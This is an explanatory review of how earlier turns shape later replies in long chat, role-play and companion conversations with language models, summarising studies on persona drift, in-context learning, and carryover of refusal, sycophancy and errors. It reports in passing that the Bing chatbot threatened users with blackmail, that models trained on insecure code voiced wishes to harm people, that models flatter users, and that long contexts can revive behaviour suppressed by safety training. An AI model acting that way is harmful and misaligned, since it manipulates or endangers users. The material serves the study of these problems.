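# How earlier turns shape later behaviour in long role-play and persona conversations with language models

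## What does it mean for a conversation with a language model to be path dependent?

In the broad sense, a conversation with a language model is path dependent when the model's next reply depends on the course of the conversation so far, not only on the latest message. The term comes from the social sciences, where it describes technologies, laws and institutions whose present form depends partly on their past. Path dependence matters for chat models because people now have very long conversations with them, such as stories that run to hundreds of messages or months of daily talk with an artificial companion. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. The researchers argue that the risk often builds across the whole dialogue, without a single tipping point.

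How firmly the earlier conversation holds a model to a character, a mood or a mistake is an empirical question, and the findings conflict. Characters that someone assigns to a model at the start often fade, while habits and relationships that build up over many turns can persist. (A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model.)

### How a chat model produces a reply

Developers train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A chat model does the same with text laid out as messages. Hugging Face publishes widely used software for running open models, and its guide *Chat templates* explains how the software prepares this text. It takes a list of messages, each labelled system, user or assistant, and joins them into a single sequence,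 usually ending with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the sequence. In the guide's example, the system message describes a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the reply explains in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food. The one-sentence system message was enough to produce the dialect without retraining the model.

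That sentence is a system prompt: instructions from the developer or operator, which come before the conversation and often assign the model a character. With it, the whole procedure fits on one line:

r_t = f(p, h_(t−1), u_t)

Here t numbers the exchanges, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply, which count as two turns. The system prompt is p, the user's new message is u_t, and the reply is r_t. The conversation history h_(t−1) contains all earlier turns in order, from u_1 and r_1 to u_(t−1) and r_(t−1). The function f is the model together with the procedure that picks its tokens. That procedure usually involves chance, so f gives a probability distribution over possible replies, and r_t is one draw from it. The next reply depends on h_t, which is h_(t−1) with u_t and r_t added to the end.

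The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide to the company's Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" because the developer sends the full history with each request, although a newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold it for a few minutes between messages. Developers can also make up the earlier assistant messages. Researchers do this in prefill tests, in which a model must continue a conversation whose earlier replies someone else wrote.

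The user also contributes to path dependence, because what a person types next depends on the reply they just got. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, separates static tests, which use a fixed transcript, from interactive ones, in which the model's reply changes what comes next. A static test can isolate the model's response to a given history, but it can't show how the person would have responded to a different reply.

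### Personas, role-play and companions

A persona is a character that the model maintains across its replies, with a manner of speaking, opinions, and perhaps a name and a past. Training gives chat models a default persona, the helpful assistant. People mostly get a different one by describing it in the prompt. The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) says this method is common because it is simple and effective and needs no training.

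Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, treat everything a dialogue system does as role-play, including being a helpful assistant. A prompt can describe a character only briefly, so the conversation fills in the details and may override the description. They liken the model to an improvising actor and use the game of twenty questions as an example. A model asked to think of an object does not settle on one unless it writes the object down, for instance in hidden notes. Instead, it gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. On this view, a character is whatever remains consistent with the text so far, and a user can steer it, knowingly or not, into a part its designers never intended. Shanahan and colleagues are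 describing behaviour rather than measuring it, and they mainly have in mind the raw model, before developers train it to be an assistant.

Even if the model works the same way in both, role-play in the everyday sense differs from ordinary assistance in whether people mean what they write. Someone who asks an assistant about a rash has one or knows someone who does. In role-play, the user and the model both write lines for characters, and a line can be false, cruel or despairing without anyone meaning it. The user may therefore be speaking personally or in character, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text.

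With companion apps, path dependence can extend across separate conversations. New York law defines an "AI companion" as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship, in part by retaining information on prior interactions (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition doesn't mention memory and is instead based on whether the system can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. An app would probably need to store something to do that for weeks, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Latitude makes a text-adventure game narrated by a language model. Its guide *Playing AI Dungeon* explains that when a story exceeds the limit, the game usually cuts the oldest parts, which can feel to players like forgetting. The game's memory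 system compensates by compressing stretches of story and retrieving some of them later. The companion app Replika, according to its maker, has memories that users can see and add to, as well as a deeper layer that draws on patterns in their overall conversation history.

So for a companion app the formula needs another input, the stored memory, and h shrinks to whatever part of the history still fits in the model's input. An early turn can then affect a reply months later, even though its words are no longer in that input. Removing the stored information can take several steps. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to clear it from anywhere else it appears, such as the memory summary, files and connected apps.

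### Four claims

"The conversation shapes the model" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest sense is that history affects replies. This is always true in general, because the model takes the history as input, but in a particular case a different history may make no difference. Researchers can test a case by keeping the system prompt and the last message fixed, editing the history, and comparing the replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this with five models on tasks such as coding, mathematics and database queries, where the user revealed the instructions bit by bit. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's messages and scored the new final answer. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1, because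 large gains on tasks that call software functions were partly offset by large losses on coding. In a subset of 264 conversations, padding the replacements to the original length gave almost the same gain as leaving them short (0.068 against 0.069), so the shorter text does not explain the improvement.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time, in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. Of these edits, 57.6% left the score unchanged, 31.5% improved it and 10.8% lowered it. When they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, with the randomness setting at zero, only 43 had the same outcome (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs, so a test has to compare many changed replies rather than rely on one.

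Replies in real chats often don't need the full history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that 36.4% of the user turns they examined made sense without any history, and that keeping only the last exchange often gave replies as good as keeping everything. Sometimes the history made replies worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method, and the model carried over a setting from the old code that was a bug in the new code. But these chats were about things like coding, science and creative writing, and I would not expect the result to transfer to a companion relationship, which depends on continuity.

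Lock-in is the stronger claim that an effect outlasts whatever produced it. Suppose a system prompt has the model play a cynic for forty turns, and then the developer removes the instruction. If the replies stay more cynical than those in a matched conversation that never had the instruction, that is lock-in, and the size of the remaining gap is the hysteresis. The matched conversation is essential because the model may answer that sort of question a little cynically even without the instruction.

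When a user takes back something they said in a chat, the old words stay in the history next to the correction. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tracked how much eight models depended on each mention in conversations that gave a value and later replaced it. At the update, every model depended more on the mention of the new value than on the mention of the old one. Four turns later, by the paper's count, four models no longer showed a detectable difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. This is good evidence that replaced information still has some influence on the model's probabilities. However, the evidence concerns stated values, and a character or a mood may behave differently.

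A conversation can be path dependent without its history gaining influence as it gets longer, since an effect could lock in after three turns and never get stronger. To test whether the influence grows, a study can build the same kind of history at several lengths, say 5, 20 and 80 turns, and measure how far the replies at each length differ from replies given without that history. A difference that grows with length supports the claim, while a flat or shrinking one counts against it. Reports that models behave worse late in long chats don't settle the question. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, as Morrin and colleagues note, that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. That fits a growing influence of the conversation, but it fits a weakening influence of the instructions at the top equally well. Longer conversations also contain more text and more repetitions of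 whatever the model has been doing, so a study has to vary these separately to learn which one matters.

Path dependence in the strict sense is about order. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, an essay in political science, sorts processes by how much of the past one must know to predict the next outcome. In a state-dependent process, a fixed and finite set of states holds everything relevant. In what he calls a "phat-dependent" process (an anagram of "path"), past events matter but their sequence does not. Only where the sequence can matter as well does he speak of path dependence. (He also uses "lock-in" differently, for a choice that has become the best one because enough people have already made it.)

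His main example is an urn with one maroon and one brown ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. Chance in the early draws can permanently affect the share of maroon balls, which may settle at any value. The order of the draws doesn't matter, though. Three maroon draws followed by a brown one leave the same mix of balls as a brown draw followed by three maroon ones. Carryover, where a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next, could work like this. Several flattering replies might make further flattery more likely for the rest of the conversation, wherever they came among the other replies.

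*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) uses a model with even less memory, a chain with two states, in which a behaviour is either present or absent in a turn and the next state depends only on the current one. In an invented example, the behaviour has a probability of 0.9 after a turn that contains it and 0.1 after a turn that doesn't, so it tends to persist. Starting with the behaviour makes it more likely in later turns, but this effect shrinks by a fifth at every step, and after twenty steps only about 1% of it remains. Page gives the general result, the Ergodic Theorem: the long-run pattern is the same wherever the process began, provided there is a finite set of states, the rules for moving between them are fixed, and every state can be reached from every other. A behaviour can therefore persist from turn to turn even when the start of a conversation doesn't determine how it ends.

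To test whether order affects a chat model's replies, researchers can swap two blocks of conversation and keep the last message the same. For example, one version could have twenty turns of banter followed by twenty about a bereavement, and the other could have the reverse. A consistent difference between the two sets of replies supports strict path dependence, and no difference beyond the usual variation between sampled replies counts against it. The blocks have to read naturally in either order. Shuffling single turns would mostly test how the model handles an incoherent conversation.

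### One message after three histories

Take an invented case. The last message is "I don't see the point any more", and three different conversations might come before it.

Suppose the user has spent a few turns trying to rescue a hollandaise that has split twice. They are presumably upset about the sauce, so a page of crisis hotline numbers would baffle them. The model should sympathise, offer one more fix or an easier sauce, and perhaps ask lightly whether anything else is bothering them.

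Suppose the same words come after 80 turns of tragic romance, in which the user plays Elena, one of two lovers in a besieged city, and writes her lines in quotation marks with a little narration around them. If the message follows that format, it is probably Elena's, and her lover can answer it. If it comes without quotation marks or narration, unlike the user's earlier messages, the model should briefly drop the character and ask whether the user is speaking as Elena or as themselves. Asking when there is no need spoils the scene, but if the model doesn't ask, a person in danger could get an answer from a doomed lover, who may well agree that there is no point.

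When the sentence follows 80 turns in which the user has confided about their real life, there is little doubt about what it refers to. The user has lost a job, has hardly slept for a month and no longer answers a sister's calls. In this case the reply should ask plainly whether the user is thinking about suicide and help them reach another person, maybe the sister. The model can suggest her only because earlier turns mention her.

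A model that couldn't see the history would have to treat all three messages alike. The best it could do is ask each user what they mean, which would be adequate after the hollandaise but a poor response after the confiding. So depending on the history, or on its order, is not in itself a fault. Suppose the user writes "this is me now, not Elena" during the romance. If that sentence comes directly before the last message, it greatly changes how the model should read that message. If it comes forty turns earlier and the story has long since resumed, it matters much less, even though the two conversations contain the same turns.

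Path dependence becomes a problem when a reply depends on the wrong things in the history. Both of the long conversations are full of despair, and a model that had picked up only the tone, or only the habit of answering as the lover, could not tell them apart. Even a perfect reading of the transcript might not reveal the user's state of mind. Morrin and colleagues point out that two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. The model should therefore ask its question in both of the long conversations, because the history only makes one answer more likely.

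## Why do earlier turns influence what the model says later?

Most writing is consistent. A narrator who is sarcastic on the first page is usually still sarcastic on the tenth, and a forum user who misspells a word tends to misspell it again. A model that learns to predict text therefore predicts better if it picks up who seems to be writing and how. This ability to pick up a pattern from the input, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Researchers usually study it by giving a model a list of worked examples, but a conversation history works as a list of examples too. If the history contains forty replies from a sardonic innkeeper, the next reply will most likely be sardonic as well.

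### Each turn as evidence about who is speaking

One explanation treats in-context learning as inference. Suppose that only two characters could be writing the model's replies, a cynic (c) and the ordinary assistant (a). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

log [P(c | x) / P(a | x)] = log [P(c) / P(a)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | a)]

where x is the conversation so far. The left side is the log-odds of the cynic, which is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when the cynic is ahead. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, the starting position that training has left. The second measures how much better the cynic explains the text than the assistant does. Each turn contributes to it, so evidence can build up. A bitter joke about marriage adds a lot, because a cynic would often write it and an assistant rarely would.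 "The capital of Peru is Lima" adds almost nothing. The next reply is then a mixture of what the two characters would write, weighted by their probabilities.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula for how a model's predictions change with the number of examples. For one pattern and its competitors, it is

p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

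Here n is the number of examples of the pattern in the input, and p(n) is the probability the model assigns to another one. The priors ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the starting probabilities of the pattern and of its competitors. P₊ is the probability of an example if the pattern holds, and P₋ is its probability under the competitors. K, the efficiency, sets how much a single example counts. In tests on artificial data, K was generally higher for longer examples, which carry more information.

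Each example raises the log-odds of the pattern by the same amount, K log(P₊/P₋). The log-odds can grow without limit, but p(n) can't rise above P₊, so the observed behaviour levels off even as more examples add evidence for the pattern.

The formula also separates two ways training might suppress a behaviour. Training could lower ρ₊, the behaviour's prior, making the behaviour less likely at the start, or it could lower P₊ by damaging the model's knowledge of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch on strings of symbols from five random processes, then trained further on just one of the five. A modest amount of further training sharply lowered the priors of the other four processes but left the models' knowledge of them largely intact, so a run of examples could bring the suppressed patterns back. Larger models needed more of this training to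 prevent that. A different method, which rewards the model for preferring one process over the others, changed the models' knowledge of the processes, including the favoured one. In full-size chat models, safety training made unwanted behaviour less likely at the start, but a long enough context could still bring it back.

None of this proves that models apply Bayes' rule. On seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, and three formulas not based on Bayesian theory had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. On the artificial data, though, the Bayesian formula was the best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues accept that the results are only compatible with the Bayesian interpretation. The formula also assumes that all the examples are alike and point the same way, which is rarely true of a conversation.

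Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the same reasoning to personas. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 questions with answers that all fitted one persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and measured the probability that the next answer would fit too. It rose slowly, then steeply, and then flattened out, as expected if evidence adds up in log-odds. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, N. In their formula, it is proportional to N^(1−α), where α is a fitted constant. If α were 0.5, four times as many examples would provide only twice the evidence.

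They also pushed the model's internal activations directly towards or away from the persona. This shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, as a change in the prior would. A formula combining the effects of the examples and the activation changes predicted behaviour in conditions left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. The larger Llama 3.1 70B began to match a persona after only a few examples. These results are the most direct evidence for the idea that examples shift a model towards a character. But every example in the persona tests fitted the persona, so the tests don't show how many contrary examples would undo the effect.

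In a conversation, evidence also arrives one turn at a time, with the model's own replies in between. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a difference by showing seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin, one flip per turn, and comparing each prediction with the one that Bayes' rule gives. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models tended to stay too close to 50% and larger ones often became too confident. Putting the same flips into a single prompt produced visibly different predictions, mainly in the smaller models.

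Taking part in the conversation also affected the models' judgement. In another test, the models read posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models favoured the poster more when they were chatting with a simulated version of that person than when they read the same facts without replying. A neutral reasoner would reach the same verdict either way, so inference about the facts can't fully explain the difference.

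*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) suggests that the model's own replies might matter because they often contain guesses about the user, which stay in the history and can shape later replies. In Yao's example, a user with a report due in the morning says repeatedly that they are tired and don't want to write it. The model has already inferred that the report matters to the user, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish. Yao gives no experimental evidence for this explanation, but one could test it by removing the guesses from the earlier replies and checking whether the model then accepts the refusal.

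### Where the characters come from

If a conversation is evidence about who is speaking, there must be a set of possible speakers. Shanahan and colleagues say these come from the training text, which includes novels, screenplays, interviews and biographies. They use "superposition" to mean a probability distribution over the characters that still fit, like the objects still possible in their game of twenty questions. This is close to the Bayesian account, but it adds that characters come with plots. When a conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the rejected lover's lines become likely, even if nobody asked for that character. Shanahan and colleagues mention the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, which told users that it loved them and threatened some with blackmail.

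Assistant training should make one character much more probable than others at the start of a conversation, but later behaviour depends heavily on how well defined that character is. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) argues that it is poorly defined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the essay as claiming that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character and that patterns from the training data fill the gaps. If that is right, the Bayesian account suggests why a conversation might pull a model away from the assistant character. A vague character could plausibly write many different replies, so each reply has a fairly low probability under that character. The actual replies are more probable under a more specific character who fits the conversation, so that character becomes more probable with every turn. The theory predicts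 this effect, but it still needs to be measured.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a recent version of the character account, in which a model first learns to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Before this kind of training became routine, developers could get a rudimentary assistant from a plain text predictor by placing sample dialogues before the user's message. The paper cites a 2021 prompt with fourteen such dialogues. So context can lead a model to play even the helpful assistant, much as it can lead a model to play a pirate or a cynic.

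Marks and colleagues draw most of their evidence from training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that the sort of character who would slip security holes into someone's program is often malicious. The models did not show this wider change when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, because doing what someone asks is not a sign of malice. If the same holds within a conversation, a villain's speech that the user requested should affect the model's later replies less than the same speech without a request. That would be reassuring for role-play, but the experiments changed the models' weights, so they can't show what happens when only the conversation history changes.

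Anthropic, where the three researchers work, also says in its summary of its *persona selection model* that it is unsure how completely the account explains the behaviour of assistants. It worries that models with longer and more intensive training after the text-prediction stage may behave less like characters.

### Why early instructions can lose influence

The mechanisms described so far strengthen the influence of earlier turns, but another can weaken it. Nearly all chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses an operation called attention to set how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. The attention weights add up to one, so as a conversation grows, the system prompt shares a fixed total with more text. With equal weights, a system prompt of 100 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, and 1% in one of 10,000.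 Real weights are far from equal, and training can teach a model to favour the system prompt. Still, this dilution is one proposed reason why assigned characters fade. Ko and Geiping mention an earlier experiment that shows such fading, in which the persona of LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of chat with itself.

Examples can also have more influence than an instruction even before the instruction's effect has faded. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models in words how often a coin landed on heads. The statement had little effect on models without assistant training, which kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Models with assistant training did somewhat better, especially when the coin always landed the same way. A list of actual flips changed the predictions much more reliably. By analogy, a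 system prompt that describes a cheerful character may have less effect than twenty gloomy replies in the history, although a coin is much simpler than a character.

The same experiments provide some evidence of forgetting. Gupta and colleagues gave eight small models from 2023 and 2024 a sequence of 100 coin flips in which the coin's bias switched halfway. They described the models' predictions with a running count of heads and tails, multiplying both counts by a retention factor γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1, old flips keep their full weight. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31, where a flip has only about 3% of its original weight three flips later, to 0.91, where it takes about seven flips to lose half. Gupta and colleagues say that assistant training generally makes models forget faster, but in one of the three pairs they could compare, the trained model forgot more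 slowly.

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) also reports retention factors below 1, using dice and random numbers instead of coins. In both studies the source of the data changed halfway through, so forgetting some of the earlier data was useful. A model might keep more of a conversation in which nothing seems to have changed.

It is less clear whether attention causes the forgetting. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the amount of attention on a stretch of flips and the quality of the estimate (0.02 for flips from one bias and −0.03 for the other). Zhang and colleagues report that, in one model, more attention to past data was strongly associated with predictions closer to their forgetting formula. Yet they write in their introduction that the quality of the inference is decoupled from the size of the attention scores.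 The forgetting itself shows up in the predictions, so it seems safer to rely on that than on any one explanation of it.

### If evidence accumulates, and if it decays

A toy example with invented numbers shows how much depends on forgetting. A character starts at odds of 1 to 99, or −4.6 in log-odds, and each turn in character adds 1.5. In the formula of Arora and colleagues, that increase corresponds roughly to K = 1, P₊ = 0.9 and P₋ = 0.2. Contrary turns, in which the model is out of character, subtract 1.5.

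With no forgetting, 30 turns in character add 45, and the log-odds reach 40.4. Getting back to even odds then takes about 27 contrary turns (40.4 divided by 1.5). Suppose instead that only 80% of the accumulated evidence carries over to each new turn, while the starting odds do not decay. The total is 1.5 after the first turn and 0.8 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 2.7 after the second. It levels off near 7.5, where the 20% lost at each turn equals the 1.5 gained. After 30 turns, a single contrary turn reduces the total from about 7.5 to 4.5, just below the 4.6 needed for even odds.

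| Turns in character | Probability of the character, no forgetting | Contrary turns needed | Probability of the character, 80% kept | Contrary turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 2 | 61% | 1 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 7 | 89% | 1 |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 27 | 95% | 1 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 97 | 95% | 1 |

When evidence from earlier turns fades, the number of contrary turns needed to undo them depends on the assumptions. In Gupta and colleagues' running count, the starting point fades along with everything else. If the initial odds against the character fade in the same way here, undoing 30 turns takes four contrary turns instead of one. If the initial odds don't fade and each turn keeps 95% of the evidence, it can take up to 11. The number has a ceiling in all these cases, so beyond a certain length, a longer conversation is no harder to redirect.

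Slower growth in the evidence does not guarantee such a ceiling. In the persona formula of Bigelow and colleagues, each extra example counts for less, but the result depends on the difference between the number of examples for the persona and the number against it. If the formula also held for mixed examples, which they did not test, undoing a longer run in character would still take more contrary examples.

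Forgetting could also make an assigned character fade while leaving a habit in place. Suppose a system prompt adds 6 to the log-odds of a character and the model then writes neutral replies. If 80% of that carries over at each turn, about 0.6 is left after ten turns. A habit that the model shows in every reply gets new evidence each time, so it can stay near its maximum strength indefinitely.

Some turns in a real conversation influence the model more than others. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped below. The paper notes that the amount of evidence varies enormously with the text. One plain sentence from a user, such as "stop the story, I need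 to talk to you about something real", might outweigh dozens of lines of dialogue.

The table also shows that how well a model stays in character is not enough to tell us how hard the character is to dislodge. With no forgetting, the character looks equally secure after 10 turns and after 100, but dislodging it takes 7 contrary turns in the first case and 97 in the second. Whether redirection gets harder as a conversation grows depends on whether the evidence accumulates or decays, and we can't determine that from theory alone.

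## Does a model tend to repeat what it has already done?

Models tend to repeat themselves, but simple counts of repeated behaviour exaggerate how much one reply causes the next. A model may refuse twice in a row because the first refusal made a second more likely, or because the user asked two dangerous questions. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the earlier replies and keep everything else the same. So far, they have studied habits such as refusing, agreeing with the user or making mistakes, mostly in quizzes and work tasks. They haven't tested characters assigned to the model.

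### Counting repeated behaviour

*Old Habits Die Hard*, by Adi Simhi, Fazl Barez and colleagues, is the broadest measurement of carryover. They built conversations from six existing question sets. Two contain trivia and test for factual errors. Two contain requests that models often refuse, such as one for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. The other two test sycophancy. In one, the user claims expertise and gives a wrong answer, so the sycophantic reply is to agree. In the other, the user gives the right answer but claims to be usually wrong, so the sycophantic reply is to reject that answer.

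Three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) each had 100 conversations per set. Every conversation had 20 turns, each made up of a question and an answer. The researchers placed similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. They coded each reply for whether it showed the behaviour, mostly by searching for telltale phrases. In a manual check of 900 replies, 6.5% had the wrong code.

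To these codes they fitted the two-state chain described earlier, known as a Markov chain. Their measure of carryover is the chain's trace:

trace = P(behaviour | behaviour) + P(no behaviour | no behaviour)

If a model refuses 70% of the time whatever it did before, it refuses after a refusal with probability 0.7 and complies after complying with probability 0.3. The trace is their sum, which is 1 for this or any other constant rate. A trace above 1 means the behaviour is more likely after itself than after its absence, and at 2 the model would never switch. The average across models and question sets was 1.31. Refusal had the highest values (1.57 and 1.59), followed by sycophancy (1.33 and 1.14) and factual errors (1.13 and 1.12).

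A high chance of repetition shows carryover only if the behaviour is less likely when it hasn't just occurred. On one trivia set, an error followed an error 74% of the time and followed a correct answer 62% of the time. The paper treats the 74% as a strong effect, but the errors were mostly due to hard questions, since they were also common after correct answers.

On SORRY-Bench, the models refused with probability 0.90 after a refusal and 0.33 after a reply that wasn't a refusal. The gap of 0.57 is the chain's second eigenvalue, which equals the trace (0.90 + 0.67) minus 1. The chain implies that the gap shrinks by this same factor with each further reply, to 0.32 after two replies and 0.06 after five. The chance of a refusal is therefore about 78% five replies after a refusal, and about 72% five replies after a reply that wasn't one.

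In real conversations, a model's behaviour probably depends on somewhat more of the history than it does in the fitted chain. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two or three replies back still affected the next reply, but much less than the most recent reply did.

### Could similar questions explain the pattern?

A high trace can arise even if earlier replies have no effect on later ones. For example, a model might refuse 95% of requests about weapons and 20% of requests about gossip, regardless of its earlier replies. If half of the conversations were about weapons and half about gossip, a refusal would follow a refusal 82% of the time, because most refusals would come from conversations about weapons. A non-refusal would follow a non-refusal 76% of the time. These add up to a trace of 1.58, about what Simhi and colleagues measured for refusal. They deliberately put similar questions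 side by side, so differences between topics are a serious alternative explanation for their result.

In one of two checks, the researchers shuffled the questions so that consecutive questions were unrelated, and the average trace fell to 1.06. The paper concludes that carryover depends on a coherent conversation. That may be true, but the trace would also fall if most of it came from similarity between consecutive questions, so the result fits both explanations.

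The other, more informative check used only Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller pool of questions. It compared the model's answers to the same question after a reply that showed the behaviour and after one that didn't.

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous behaviour (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
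| Factual error, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user unsure but right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The paper describes the results in the last column as consistent with the main ones, but the effects match in direction and differ greatly in size. With the question held fixed, the previous reply's apparent effect on refusal drops from nearly 60 percentage points to 17 in one set and 5 in the other. The effect on sycophancy stays much closer to its main result, at 20 and 13 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the last column covers one model and a different sample of questions. Still, similar questions probably account for most of the persistence of refusal, and the previous reply may well influence sycophancy more than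 it influences refusal.

Conversation history does affect the answers to some questions. Of the questions that came up in several of Llama's conversations, between 8% and 33% got both kinds of answer, depending on the set and the ordering. The researchers had the model always choose its most probable next token, so chance can explain little of this variation. But they didn't edit any replies, so conversations that contained a refusal also differed in other ways from those that didn't, and any of those differences could have affected the next answer.

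The paper also reports traces for two commercial models from 2025, leaving out refusal because the companies' filters would interfere. Values ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models had their highest value when the user was right but unsure.

### The angle between internal states

Simhi and colleagues also looked for carryover inside the open models. A model represents the text at each point as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. They recorded this arrow at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the model's layers. For each behaviour, they averaged the arrows for replies that showed it and for replies that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy, and only 6 to 14 for factual errors.

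Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles tended to go with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched between showing a behaviour and not showing it, its internal state turned, on average, only 77% of the way from the mean state for one to the mean state for the other. The paper calls this a "geometric trap", meaning that the further apart the two states are, the harder it is for the model to leave the one it is in.

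The correlation is real, but the claim of a trap goes further than the evidence supports. The 18 points cluster by behaviour, so the result largely reflects that refusal scores high on both measures and factual error scores low. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the angles hardly changed but the traces fell almost to 1, so a wide angle can't be enough to keep a model in its current state. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish causation.

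### Planting mistakes in the history

The cleanest evidence of cause and effect comes from a deliberately simple, repetitive task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In each exchange, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, varied the share that were wrong, and tested the model at the hundredth exchange. They counted an answer as correct if the latest addition was right, even when the previous total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

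Accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted mistakes in the history rose. Smaller models also did worse at the hundredth exchange than at the start, even with a perfect history. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 showed almost none of this decline with length, but planted mistakes still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect of planted mistakes comes from the same tendency as in-context learning, since a history full of errors is evidence that the speaker makes errors.

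Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which makes them reason before answering, however, were just as accurate even when all the earlier answers in the history were wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and the software removes old reasoning from the history, so they may have worked out each addition afresh. Telling the other models to check their work did not fully remove the effect of earlier errors.

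A model can still be misled by an error it has recognised. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle and looked only at cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Models from the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without one.

Models may also repeat the specific mistake they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions into the conversation, some from the user and some from the assistant. More than 75% of the wrong answers that seven open models then gave matched one already in the conversation. If a question has four options and one wrong answer has already appeared, about a third of wrong answers would match it by chance. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, whether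 or not those answers were correct.

### When the user reveals a task bit by bit

Many people explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this, using 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the gradual version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one by one, ending with the melting. Three hours looks like the right answer until the user mentions the melting, which makes it five.

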